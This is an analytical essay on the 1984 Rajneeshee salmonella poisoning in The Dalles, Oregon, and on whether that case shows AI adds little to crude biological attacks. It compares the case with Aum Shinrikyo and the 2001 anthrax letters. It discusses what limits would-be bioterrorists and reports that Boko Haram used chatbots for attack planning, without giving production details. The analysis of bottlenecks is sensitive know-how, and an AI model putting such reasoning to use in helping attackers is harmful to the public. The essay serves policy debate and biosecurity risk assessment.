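# The 1984 Rajneeshee salmonella attack as a precedent in AI bioterror debates

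## The 1984 attack in The Dalles and how it was found out

In September and October 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant food in the nearby town of The Dalles with *Salmonella*, a common cause of food poisoning, and 751 people fell ill. The case now comes up in debates about whether AI makes biological attacks easier. Some people argue that AI adds little to attacks of this kind, because a small group carried one out decades before any AI system could have helped.

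Bioterrorism is the deliberate use of a biological agent (a microbe or toxin that can cause disease) against people by a non-state group or individual for a political, religious or ideological end. The baseline is what an attacker could achieve without AI, using books, the internet and other people. Uplift is how much AI increases a person's chance of success, or the harm done, over that baseline. The attack in The Dalles is evidence about the baseline, so it matters what resources the attackers had and what they achieved with them. The main scientific account is *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination*, which Török, Tauxe and colleagues, epidemiologists from the federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC) and the state of Oregon, published in the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA) in 1997.

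### A commune at odds with its county

The attackers were Rajneeshees, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh. In 1981 the group bought a large ranch in Wasco County, an area of orchards and wheat farms with about 21,000 residents, and began building a city there called Rajneeshpuram. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) describes early friction with the neighbors over the zoning of the ranch, which was agricultural land. Opponents also challenged the city's charter in court, which delayed construction.

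By then the group had learned that a few dozen votes could decide a local election. From 1982, members moved into the village of Antelope, outnumbered its residents, took control of the town council and renamed the place Rajneesh, according to Pacific University's *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election*. The group next sought control of the county, which issued permits the commune needed. Three elected officials governed the county, and two of their seats were up for election on November 6, 1984.

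The commune's leaders openly bused in about 3,000 homeless people from cities across the country, the Associated Press reported in *Wasco clerk rejects new voters* (1984). The Rajneeshees denied that this had anything to do with votes. The leaders also secretly planned to keep other people from voting. Ma Anand Sheela, Rajneesh's secretary and in practice the ruler of the commune, wanted the residents of The Dalles, the county seat, to be too sick to vote. She turned to Ma Anand Puja, a trained nurse who ran the commune's medical corporation, which had clinics and a medical laboratory. About a dozen members took part, according to Food Safety News' *Salmonella Bioterrorism*. Members later testified that the restaurant poisonings were a rehearsal for election day.

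Török and colleagues judged that the attack took simple equipment and skills, but the attackers were a group with money, medical staff, a working laboratory and a closed community in which to keep a secret. Even with these resources, informants said, their first attempts caused no widespread illness.

### Two waves of illness

*Salmonella* was rare in the area. The local health department had reported only 16 samples of it from patients between 1980 and 1983, and it recorded no cases in the first eight months of 1984. On September 17 it began to hear from people who had fallen ill after eating at one of two restaurants. The following week the reports jumped and came from customers and staff of restaurants all over town. On September 25 the department closed every salad bar in The Dalles, and the state asked the CDC for help.

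Török and colleagues counted 751 cases. Laboratory tests confirmed 388 of them; the other 363 met a definition based on symptoms, namely diarrhea together with at least three others, such as fever or vomiting. At least 45 people went to hospital. There were no reported deaths, although a baby whose mother had the infection came close to dying, according to The New Republic's *Bhagwan's Biggest Gamble*. (The same article has this as the largest *Salmonella* epidemic in American history, which goes too far. It was the largest foodborne outbreak reported to the CDC in 1984.)

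The illness came in two waves. Of the 674 patients with a known date of first symptoms, 88 fell ill between September 9 and 18 and 586 between September 19 and October 10. Ten of the town's 38 restaurants accounted for nearly all the cases. Only 11 patients had been in contact with someone who was ill but had not eaten or worked at a restaurant. The infection therefore did not sustain itself in the town, and new cases fell abruptly after the salad bars closed.

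The scheme failed to win the election. On October 10 the county clerk, Sue Proffitt, rejected all new voter registrations and required applicants to attend hearings. The New Republic reported that officials accepted 14 of the roughly 200 people who came to the first hearing. The only publicly declared Rajneeshee candidate withdrew on October 26, and on election day 249 residents of Rajneeshpuram voted, almost none of them in the county races. Two days later, the Oregon Daily Emerald (1984) carried a report that the group had "largely boycotted the election". Other county residents, many of whom already suspected a plot, turned out in record numbers, according to the Associated Press's 2001 article *Bioterror attack haunts town*.

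The commune never looked likely to outvote the rest of the county. Turner and colleagues estimate that it could have cast about 5,500 votes even if every homeless recruit had been registered, against about 14,000 for the rest of the county. The leaders never carried out the election-day poisoning. Turner and colleagues attribute this partly to closer scrutiny from health officials and the collapse of the busing program, and partly to the difficulty of repeating the attack.

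### How the epidemiologists worked

The investigators used two standard study designs to find out what the sick had in common that the healthy did not. A case-control study starts with people who are ill and people who are not, and compares what they did beforehand. A cohort study starts with a whole group, such as the staff of a restaurant, and compares how often people with and without a particular exposure fell ill.

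For the case-control study, investigators took patients who had eaten at only one restaurant in the week before falling ill and asked who had eaten with them. Companions who had stayed well and had eaten at no other restaurant served as controls. The investigators could compare individual foods at four restaurants, and at all four, illness was associated with eating from the salad bar. At one of them, the odds of having eaten lettuce were 188 times as high among the sick as among the well. The 95% confidence interval for this odds ratio ran from 37 to 1,157, so the exact figure means little, but even 37 would be a very strong association. Oddly, the suspect foods differed from one restaurant to the next.

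The employees were a useful group to study because they ate at work and investigators could reach nearly all of them. Of those who ate from their own restaurant's salad bar, 54% became ill, compared with 30% of those who did not. Eight of the ten affected restaurants in town had a salad bar, compared with three of the other 28.

So the salad bars were the vehicle. How the bacteria had reached them was much harder to explain, and Török and colleagues went through the usual suspects:

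- **Water.** Two separate systems supplied the affected restaurants, unaffected restaurants shared the same supply, and tap water samples tested clean.
- **Suppliers.** The team traced 40 foods that at least four of the restaurants served. No supplier or distributor had provided any one of them to more than four restaurants, and the two restaurants in the first wave had no supplier in common.
- **Kitchen staff.** Many employees were infected and some worked while ill, so they may have spread the bacteria further. But new cases had already been falling for several days when the health department sent infected staff home.

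Two of the affected restaurants hosted 20 private banquets during the outbreak, with salad bars stocked from the same sources and prepared in the same kitchens as the public ones. Investigators found no cases among the banquet guests after excluding those who had also eaten at other restaurants. The food therefore seemed to have been contaminated after it left the kitchen.

Laboratory tests showed that the outbreak strain lacked a biochemical ability that about 98% of comparable *Salmonella* have. All 52 samples that the CDC analyzed in detail also carried the same plasmid, a small piece of DNA separate from the bacterium's chromosome. The same strain had therefore turned up in different foods at ten restaurants on several occasions, and no one could find a shared source.

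### Why sabotage looked unlikely

In hindsight, this points fairly clearly to somebody walking in and contaminating the food. The investigators considered that early on but rejected it, for nine reasons that Török and colleagues list.

Several of the investigators' reasons for doubting sabotage had to do with what they expected of a saboteur. They saw no motive. People in The Dalles worried about fraud in the November election, but the illness came in September, and the team did not consider that it might be a trial run. Nobody had claimed responsibility or made demands, as the team assumed a terrorist or extortionist would. Salad bars had been contaminated repeatedly over several weeks, and the team thought a saboteur would strike only once to avoid being caught. Police had found no pattern in the few reports of odd behavior among customers, and nobody had identified a disgruntled employee.

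The team had other reasons to doubt that the contamination was deliberate. A few employees had fallen ill before any of their restaurant's customers, which suggested a source in the kitchen. The team later wondered whether a failed early attempt had infected these employees. The team also knew of only two earlier reports of anyone deliberately contaminating food with a biological agent, neither of them apparently political. More complicated explanations at least involved elements documented in other outbreaks, and many thorough investigations never find a source.

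I don't think these were bad reasons at the time, but most were assumptions about human behavior, which epidemiology can't test well.

 Török and colleagues concede as much: their method can show how contamination probably occurred, but it cannot establish a motive.

Later retellings, including those by Turner and colleagues and Food Safety News, say that health authorities blamed the outbreak on food handlers. The 1997 paper says only that the source "went unrecognized", and it found no evidence that ill employees had started the outbreak.

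The Oregon congressman James Weaver thought the food-handler theory impossible, largely because of the banquets. In *The town that was poisoned*, a speech to the House of Representatives on February 28, 1985, he argued that the outbreak was sabotage. As Turner and colleagues summarize it, he pointed to the commune's medical facilities and to two county officials who had fallen ill after visiting Rajneeshpuram the previous August, and he called for a criminal investigation. His evidence was circumstantial, and critics called him paranoid and prejudiced, but he was right that the outbreak was deliberate.

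### The criminal case

In September 1985, Sheela and a group of her aides left the commune for Europe, and Rajneesh publicly accused them of a series of crimes and invited the authorities in. On October 2, state and federal investigators searched the commune's medical laboratory and found a sample of *Salmonella* Typhimurium, the type that had caused the outbreak. Laboratory tests over the following months could not distinguish it from the outbreak strain by antibiotic sensitivity, biochemical traits or plasmid DNA.

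The match was strong evidence but not conclusive on its own. Török and colleagues also report matching bacteria from three other Oregon outbreaks in 1984 and from one turkey, and nobody ever connected these to The Dalles. Commune members' testimony provided the remaining evidence, including the motive, but was too vague for investigators to link specific acts of contamination to specific dates of illness.

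West German police had arrested Sheela and Puja in October 1985, and the two women arrived in the United States the following February, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ma Sheela Gets 4 1/2 Years for Fraud, Wiretapping*. In July 1986 each received a federal sentence of four and a half years for the poisoning conspiracy. They also received state sentences, 20 years for Sheela and 15 for Puja, for the attempted murder of Rajneesh's doctor and the assault on the two county officials. But prosecutors expected Sheela to serve about four and a half years in all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Aide to Indian Guru Pleads Guilty to Charges*. Rajneesh, who was never charged over the outbreak, pleaded guilty to immigration offenses and left the country.

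Sources disagree about how long Sheela and Puja served, mostly because they count from different dates. Dunn (1988), in *Bhagwan Babe*, gives 29 months for Sheela and a release date of December 13, 1988, which fits a count from the July 1986 sentencing. The Los Angeles Times' *Bhagwan Aide Is Deported* gives two and a half years. Turner and colleagues give three years, which is about right if counted from her arrest. In 2001 the Associated Press gave four years, which fits neither count. For Puja, the Deseret News' *Guru's Ex-Aide Returns* gives 39 months, probably also counted from arrest.

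### Thirteen years to publication

The scientific account did not appear until August 1997. Food Safety News writes that JAMA "could not write about it" for the first 12 years, but does not say what prevented this. According to Török and colleagues, the CDC's findings went to state and territorial health officials and nobody submitted them for publication, so JAMA would have had no paper to hold back.

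Fear of imitation was probably part of the reason the paper wasn't published until 1997, though it never quite states this. It mentions the risk that publicity might inspire copycats, as had happened after the Tylenol cyanide poisonings of 1982, but argues that the value of greater awareness should by then outweigh that risk. It also cites the then-recent discovery that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had stockpiled and used biological agents.

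The case was never really secret. Weaver's speech was in the Congressional Record, CDC staff presented findings at a conference in April 1985, and the regional press reported the cause once investigators identified it. Török and colleagues knew of no further outbreak prompted by those reports.

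## The argument that crude attacks gain little from AI

The outbreak in The Dalles came from a crude attack, meaning an attack with a common, unmodified biological agent that does not spread widely from person to person and seldom kills. The argument that AI adds little to such attacks goes roughly as follows:

1. The attackers had little expertise.
2. They still made hundreds of people ill.
3. So knowledge was not what limited attacks of this kind.
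4. AI mainly supplies knowledge.
5. So AI adds little to them.

This argument is a reconstruction. Its individual premises have defenders, but nobody seems to have published the whole argument with the 1984 attack as the example. The conclusion is also fairly narrow, since someone could accept all five steps and still worry a great deal about AI and biological agents that spread easily or often kill.

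### Who cites the case

Writing about AI rarely uses the 1984 attack explicitly. The fullest example is *my best 11,600-word guess*, a 2026 essay published on the website Bioweapon.AI and the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay sorts past plots into successes and failures, and counts an attack as a success if the attackers managed to use a biological agent, whether or not they achieved their wider aims. The Rajneeshee attack therefore counts as a success, even though it failed to sway the election.

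According to the essay, the Rajneeshees had minimal expertise and succeeded because they chose a pathogen that required little. The other two attacks it counts as successes are a German campaign to infect Allied horses and mules in the First World War and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. A trained specialist ran the first, and the main suspect in the second was an Army microbiologist, although his guilt is still disputed. The essay concludes that "the expertise bottleneck varies by pathogen".

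That amounts to accepting something like the first three premises for one easy bacterium without generalizing them. The essay concludes that motivated groups can already carry out biological attacks and that AI may now remove some of the obstacles that made other groups fail. So people can, without contradiction, find the ease of the 1984 attack reassuring about AI and alarming about bioterrorism.

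Rasmussen (2026), in *Measles in the Midterms or Salmonella in the Salad Bar?*, uses the attack to warn about disease and political interference in the 2026 midterms. Rasmussen stresses that the bacterium was ordinary and unmodified, which would fit the argument that crude attacks gain little from AI well, but mentions AI only in passing, as one of the things that worry voters. Flynn (2026), in *Sunday Edition*, treats the attack as a matter of food defense, the protection of food from deliberate contamination.

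Most writers on AI and biology choose other precedents. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites the 2001 anthrax letters and raises the concern that people with less specialized knowledge could carry out similar attacks. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) suggests that a chatbot might have helped the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried and failed to produce biological weapons, but grants that the cult also failed for other reasons. Brent and McKelvey, in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who made his own explosives, and argue that AI models can put much of the necessary know-how into words.

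The choice of precedent largely determines the conclusion. AI looks dangerous if the example is a group that failed because it lacked expertise, but unnecessary if the example is the Rajneeshees. A better approach is to ask how much room an attacker had to improve.

### The arithmetic

Expected harm is a product of three numbers:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

If an attack has a probability *p* of succeeding without AI, using AI to improve that chance can multiply expected harm by at most 1/*p*, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If half of all attempts would succeed anyway, AI can at most double the expected harm this way. If one in a hundred would succeed, it could in principle multiply the harm by 100.

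The numbers in the table are invented and serve only to show how the formula behaves.

| Per attempt | Crude attack | Harder, deadlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without AI | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Harm per success | 100 | 100,000 |
| Expected harm without AI | 80 | 1,000 |
| Chance of success with AI | 1 (perfect help) | 0.02 |
| Expected harm with AI | 100 | 2,000 |
| Harm that AI adds | 20 | 1,000 |

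In the crude case, AI raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, to 100%, and adds 20 units of expected harm. In the other case, it raises the chance by only one point, to 2%, but adds 1,000 units. This comparison is the best version of the argument about crude attacks, but it also shows why the argument gives so little reassurance about other kinds of attack.

Perfect help is a generous assumption too, since some attempts fail for reasons that advice can't fix. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief for the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian write that untrained people who attempt violence often fail because of stress, inexperience, poor tradecraft or bad logistics. If missing knowledge accounted for only a quarter of the failures in the crude case, even perfect help would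 raise the chance of success only from 0.8 to 0.85, and would add 5 units of harm instead of 20.

But the ceiling of 1/*p* applies only to the chance of success. If AI led to two crude attempts instead of one, expected harm would rise by 80, four times what perfect help adds to a single attempt. The argument therefore holds only if crude attacks already succeed most of the time and AI leaves the number of attempts and the harm per success roughly unchanged. The five steps include neither assumption.

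### How little expertise the commune had

The first premise is only half right. Nobody in the commune seems to have been an expert in biological weapons, and the attack took only simple skills. But the commune had a nurse, a laboratory, money and about a dozen willing accomplices. Even *my best 11,600-word guess*, which calls the expertise minimal, classes the infrastructure as "institutional", though it says the attackers probably made little use of it.

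The 1984 attack is reasonable evidence that another organized group with medical staff wouldn't need AI. It is much weaker evidence about a person acting alone with no training, who would know less to begin with and so have more to gain from AI. Much of the concern about AI is about such people. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article from early 2026, quotes a warning by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people".

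The second premise, with 751 recorded cases behind it, needs little defense.

### What one success can show

The step from there to the third premise is the weakest in the argument. A single success is compatible with a wide range of success rates. If only 5% of crude attacks worked and twenty groups each made one attempt, there would be about a 64% chance of at least one success. The group that succeeded would be the one that people wrote about forty years later.

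Nobody knows how many groups have tried crude biological attacks and failed. A failed attack may go unnoticed because nobody falls ill, or because the few people who do assume they have ordinary food poisoning. Even the attack in The Dalles, which sickened hundreds, went unrecognized as sabotage for about a year. The recorded successes may therefore be a small fraction of all attempts, or nearly all of them.

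Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes a similar point in Transformer. People who study cyberattacks have a huge sample of successes and failures, whereas by Batalis's count there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. With so few cases, Batalis says, it is hard to tell whether the barrier is knowledge or something else. This is as much a reason to doubt confident claims that the third premise is false as confident claims that it is true.

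The commune's record also complicates the idea of a success rate, since its first attempts caused no widespread illness and it tried again. Suppose, to use another invented number, that each attempt had a 30% chance of working. A group that could safely make five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success. Outsiders would think the attack was easy, though most individual attempts would fail. An attacker who expected only one try would have a 30% chance, which AI could multiply by up to 3.3. The commune could keep trying because it had people and privacy and nobody suspected it, and few attackers can count on all three.

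Two ricin plots described in *my best 11,600-word guess* provide some better evidence for the third premise, one by an antigovernment militia in Minnesota in the 1990s and one by an Islamic State sympathizer in Cologne in 2018. In both, people without specialist training produced the toxin, so lack of knowledge did not hold them back at that stage. The police stopped them before they could use it, and nobody can say whether their attacks would have worked. The plots therefore support the premise only for production.

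### Whether AI mainly supplies knowledge

Many people hold some version of the fourth premise. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina says that AI helps mainly with the knowledge needed to make dangerous pathogens, and less with the laboratory skill, equipment and time that the work also requires. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) likewise treats access to biological knowledge as only one in a series of things that would all have to go right for an attacker.

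But "knowledge" includes both facts in a textbook and advice from someone who can look at a plan and point out what is wrong with it. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, distinguishes three ways future AI systems might help bioterrorists. They might identify dangerous viruses, coach people in laboratory work, or coach them in planning and carrying out an operation. Only the first mostly involves supplying facts. Experiments are needed to measure how far AI systems can teach tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put into words.

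Operational help is the most relevant kind for crude attacks. Byman and Subrahmanian note in the CSIS brief that AI lets individuals and small groups do things that used to take more people, time and money. These are largely resources that the commune had and someone acting alone lacks. If AI can do part of an organization's work, then the fourth premise is too narrow, and we should expect AI to give more help to attackers who lack the commune's advantages. AI still can't supply a dozen accomplices to go to ten restaurants. Byman and Subrahmanian likewise write that better planning does not replace an organization, and they expect a modest rise in the competence of lower-level attackers.

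### Why easy attacks have stayed rare

If crude attacks are so easy to carry out, it is puzzling that so few have happened. More than forty years later, the Rajneeshee attack is still the largest bioterrorist attack in American history.

The usual explanation for why terrorism is rare is that hardly anyone wants to commit it. David Manheim, founder of the nonprofit Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it, and answered that "most people don't want to do terrorism". The article adds that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science every year, and almost none of those graduates ever attack anyone. This is good evidence that skill does not create the wish to do harm, but weaker evidence about people who already have the wish and lack the skill,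 because people who finish a doctorate are not a random sample.

In the formula, intent limits the number of attempts, which supports the argument that crude attacks gain little from AI, provided that AI does not change what people want. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the people who would like to carry out a crude attack could already manage one. Enabling the other half would at most double the number of capable attackers. For an attack that only one willing person in a thousand could manage, the same help could multiply the number by a thousand. As before, the limit on AI's contribution is low for easy attacks and high for hard ones.

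What people want depends partly on what they think they can do, though. Someone with a grievance who assumes that biology is hopelessly difficult will probably never plan to use it. A chatbot that made the task look manageable could lead that person to attempt an attack, even if the task had always been manageable and the chatbot did nothing to improve the chance of success. There is little evidence on how often this would happen, but AI could matter in this way even if every premise about expertise were true.

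Terrorists also have better options for achieving what most of them want. Byman and Subrahmanian describe terrorist groups as conservative organizations that prefer cheap, reliable methods because a failed experiment can be fatal to the group. According to the CSIS brief, guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. The brief also argues that most groups have shown limited interest in biological attacks that would kill many people, partly because even very violent groups have supporters they do not want to infect. The exceptions are people who want mass death for its own sake, such as some cults and nihilistic individuals.

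In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) reach similar conclusions by asking what terrorists look for in a technology. They reduce two existing checklists to three considerations: what the technology can do, how easily terrorists can get and use it, and what effect it has on the world and on an audience. They find that AI is easy to get and use, but that it mostly makes tasks such as writing propaganda and researching targets more efficient, and they see little evidence that it offers new ways to attack. They argue that terrorists have historically adopted new means of communication quickly and advanced weapons slowly.

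The same preference for cheap and simple methods has not produced more crude biological attacks, probably because such attacks suit very few purposes. They seldom kill and they resemble natural outbreaks, which makes them a poor choice for anyone who wants to cause deaths or send a message. The Rajneeshees wanted to keep several thousand people at home on one particular day without anyone realizing why. Most terrorist groups don't have that kind of aim, so they have little use for a covert attack that makes people ill. If this is right, we can infer little from the rarity of crude attacks about how difficult they are.

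Sceptics also warn about misdirected attention. Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, argues that before September 2001 American officials were so preoccupied with exotic threats, including biological and cyber attacks, that they paid too little attention to the terrorism that was actually growing, and he sees the same mistake in current warnings about AI. Glazzard and colleagues add that money and time spent on hypothetical catastrophes cannot be spent on anything else. These are fair points about priorities, but they rest mainly on what terrorists did with earlier technology, and AI could change which methods are simple and reliable.

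### AI as a planning aid

A July 2026 study by Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, provides some evidence of how an active terrorist group uses AI. It is based on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist group in Nigeria. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) reports that both of the group's factions used several commercial chatbots to plan attacks, solve problems with weapons, manage logistics and keep their activities secret. Leaders set up dedicated teams, restricted access to trusted members and brought in trainers from abroad. Juelich concluded, in a statement in HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, that people had seriously underestimated how far terrorist groups have adopted AI and what they do with it.

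At least one jihadist group, then, evidently found a need for generative AI, which is hard to reconcile with some of what sceptics had written shortly before. In a note to their article, Glazzard and colleagues cite an observation by Thomas Hegghammer, a scholar of jihadism, that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI, because they had no operational need for it.

Still, the study falls far short of showing that AI makes biological attacks more likely. None of the uses that the former members described involved biological weapons, although Juelich reported that the group was open to weapons that cause mass casualties. Interviews with former members can establish that a group used AI and what members thought of the results, but not how many attacks would have failed or never happened without it. Sources also disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal dates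 most of them to 2023 and 2024, while Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026, and the chatbots of 2026 were far more capable than those of 2023.

The findings matter most for the conclusion that AI adds little, because they concern planning and organization, where a group could gain from AI without learning any biology. Broekaert and Clarke, terrorism researchers who have studied the Islamic State's use of technology, judge that AI makes the more likely scenarios, such as propaganda and operational planning, only moderately worse, but that small gains in efficiency can compound into large effects over time. A group that plans faster can also make more attempts, and the formula's ceiling of 1/*p* does not apply to the number of attempts.

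AI might also change which methods terrorists consider reliable. One former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," according to the Washington Examiner. Terrorist groups stay with guns and bombs largely because unfamiliar methods tend to fail. If members come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that AI makes those methods less likely to fail, they will have less reason to avoid them.

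## Why more dangerous biological agents may be different

The Rajneeshees used a mild biological agent, so their success is no evidence about agents that could kill many people. With those agents, attackers' lack of skill may be what has protected the public. If so, an AI system that supplied the missing skill would remove that protection, even if it added almost nothing to a crude attack like theirs.

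### Difficulty, lethality and spread

The word "bioterrorism" covers attacks that have little in common. Biological agents differ in how hard they are to use, what proportion of infected people they kill, and whether they spread from person to person or infect only those the attacker directly exposed.

Ease of use, lethality and contagiousness don't always go together. The *Salmonella* in The Dalles was fairly easy to use, killed nobody and hardly spread beyond the restaurants. Anthrax is far more lethal, but people almost never catch it from each other. Measles spreads more easily than nearly any other disease, yet it kills only a small share of patients in rich countries. Smallpox, since eradicated by vaccination, spread from person to person and killed about three in ten of those who caught it.

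Whether an agent spreads from person to person makes the biggest difference to the scale of harm. Let *R* be the average number of people each patient infects. If *R* is below 1, each person the attackers infect leads to an average of 1/(1 − *R*) cases in total, including their own, so an *R* of 0.5 means two cases. To cause more cases, the attackers have to reach more people themselves. If *R* is above 1, the outbreak keeps growing until immunity, public health measures or changes in behavior stop it, and the number of people the attackers reached hardly affects the total number of cases.

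In the expected-harm formula, lethality and spread raise the harm per success, while difficulty lowers the chance of success without AI. The salmonella used in the 1984 attack was low on all three. The attack's lesson extends to deadlier biological agents only if they are about as easy to use, in which case AI would add little because the public would already be in great danger.

### Three attackers compared

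Two later cases involved deadlier biological agents. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to carry out biological attacks in the early 1990s and failed. In 2001, someone mailed anthrax bacteria to American journalists and members of Congress.

| Case | Expertise | Resources | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshees, 1984 | A nurse; no known weapons expert | Money, a medical laboratory, about a dozen participants | 751 ill, no deaths |
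| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–1993 | A program head trained in veterinary medicine and virology; a medical doctor | Thousands of members, millions of dollars, its own facilities | No known casualties |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | A government specialist, if the FBI was right | A secure government laboratory, if the FBI was right | 5 dead, 17 others infected |

Money doesn't explain the outcomes, since Aum had the most and its biological attacks hurt nobody. The attacker with the most relevant expertise was the only one who killed anyone. This fits the idea that skill matters little for mild biological agents and a great deal for lethal ones, though three cases are far too few to establish it.

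The anthrax letters are also a less clear example than they seem. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on biological weapons research for the US government, was solely responsible. Ivins died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the anthrax in the letters came from.

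If the FBI was right, Ivins had knowledge, practice and a job that gave him access to a secure laboratory, all of which a novice lacks. We can't tell from this one case how far he would have got with knowledge alone. AI can't give anyone access to a secure laboratory, so the anthrax letters are weaker evidence of the danger from AI than of the danger from insiders.

The expertise behind the 2001 anthrax letters did not produce mass death either. Terrorism writer Peter Bergen points out in West Point's counterterrorism journal, CTC Sentinel (2026), that a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016, about ten times as many as the letters did. But some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin, which suggests the sender may not have wanted to kill as many people as possible. The letters are still the deadliest biological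 attack in modern American history, according to Transformer.

None of the three attackers used a biological agent that spreads well between people. The cases therefore provide some evidence about lethality and difficulty, but no direct evidence about an attack that could start a pandemic. For that, people have to rely on theory, experiments or the history of state weapons programs.

### What Aum Shinrikyo's failure shows

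Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive non-state biological weapons program discovered so far, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The cult grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s, and by 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. As in the Rajneeshee case, an election played a part. In 1990 Aum spent millions of dollars on a campaign for the Japanese parliament and won hardly any votes. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, then ordered his followers to obtain a toxin.

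Members attempted attacks with the toxin and with anthrax bacteria in 1990 and 1993. The attempts are not known to have harmed anyone, including members who accidentally exposed themselves. The authorities did not realize that attacks were taking place. When neighbors complained about one of the attempts in 1993, police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult had released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people.

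Much of what outsiders know about Aum's biological program comes from *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), first published in 2011. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the team, which interviewed former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. According to Bleek, nobody seems to have questioned key members about it in detail before then. Bleek worked on the early stages of the study and draws on it heavily, so his account does not independently confirm its findings. The interviewees were explaining their own failures many years later, and may have misremembered events or made excuses.

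#### A high barrier

Aum's failure suggests that biological weapons are very hard to make, since the group had money, time, scientists and a leader who wanted mass death. Bergen draws this conclusion and also cites the Islamic State, which at its height had some 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, but never got beyond fairly crude chemical weapons.

According to Bleek, Asahara came to a similar view and decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to get groups like his to waste their efforts.

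Bleek considers the failure overdetermined, meaning that any one of several obstacles might have been enough to cause it. The number of obstacles affects how much help an attacker would need. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has five independent stages and a 50% chance of getting through each, so the chance of completing all five is about 3%. Perfect help with one stage would raise that only to about 6%, but help that raised the chance at every stage to 80% would raise it to about 33%. A long series of obstacles therefore protects well against narrow assistance, but much less well against an adviser that is moderately useful at everything.

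Despite his reading of the history, Bergen fears that AI and synthetic biology could now lower the barriers, partly because the warnings come from leaders of the AI industry and not from politicians. This isn't a strong reason, because people who build AI systems know what the systems can do but have no special knowledge of terrorist groups, and Aum's history is largely about what happens inside such a group.

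#### The wrong experts, badly organized

Law enforcement and security officials had repeatedly told Marshall and Juelich that Aum's failure showed the risk of bioterrorism to be exaggerated. Marshall and Juelich dispute this in an article published by War on the Rocks on November 20, 2026, arguing that the cult had biologists but not the right ones. Ovchinsky (2026) summarizes the article in Russian in *ИИ и биотерроризм* ("AI and Bioterrorism").

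Seiichi Endo, who ran Aum Shinrikyo's biological program, had studied veterinary medicine and left a doctorate in virology unfinished, but the cult worked mainly with bacteria and their toxins. Danzig pointed this out at the launch of his team's study, as CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reported. A weapons program also needs people from several other disciplines, and Endo gave important tasks to members with no background in biology.

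Marshall and Juelich infer that expertise is not something a group simply has or lacks. They also cite al-Qaeda, which hoped that recruiting a specialist would be the quickest and cheapest route to a biological weapon. The microbiologist it found complained about shortages of staff, time and resources and would not do laboratory work himself. Bergen's article reports that of 79 jihadists behind five major attacks on Western targets, more than half had been to university, and more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject, most often engineering. A group can therefore have many well-educated members and still have nobody who knows the relevant biology.

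The other half of their argument concerns how the group was organized. Secrecy kept knowledge from the people who needed it, the hierarchy gave technical decisions to leaders who didn't understand them, and rivalry encouraged members to press ahead with poorly tested projects. The CNAS report likewise describes leaders who exaggerated the progress of their pet projects to please Asahara.

Marshall and Juelich argue that AI could help future groups with both kinds of problem, citing Juelich's interviews with former members of Boko Haram. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026, which settles the disagreement between the press reports. Marshall and Juelich conclude that officials can no longer treat the past failures of well-resourced groups as evidence that such groups will fail again.

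#### Weighing the two readings

That conclusion goes a little too far, because a failure is still evidence, though weak. Suppose someone thinks a group like Aum is equally likely to have a 10% or a 50% chance of success. After seeing one such group fail, that person should raise the probability of the lower figure from 50% to about 64%. This change is real but too small to base a policy on, and it should be smaller still if the group that failed was unusually incompetent.

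The question is therefore how unusual Aum's faults were. Some were peculiar to the cult, such as Asahara's whims and a fascination with science-fiction weapons. Others are probably common to any group that plans mass murder, because such a group has to hide, and hiding makes it hard to hire the right people, check results with outsiders or admit mistakes. Although the Japanese police pursued the cult very laxly, their occasional actions led it to shelve its weapons programs several times, and Danzig called paranoia "an important disruptive factor" in such programs. To the extent that secrecy causes bad organization, bad organization is part of the barrier that any such group faces.

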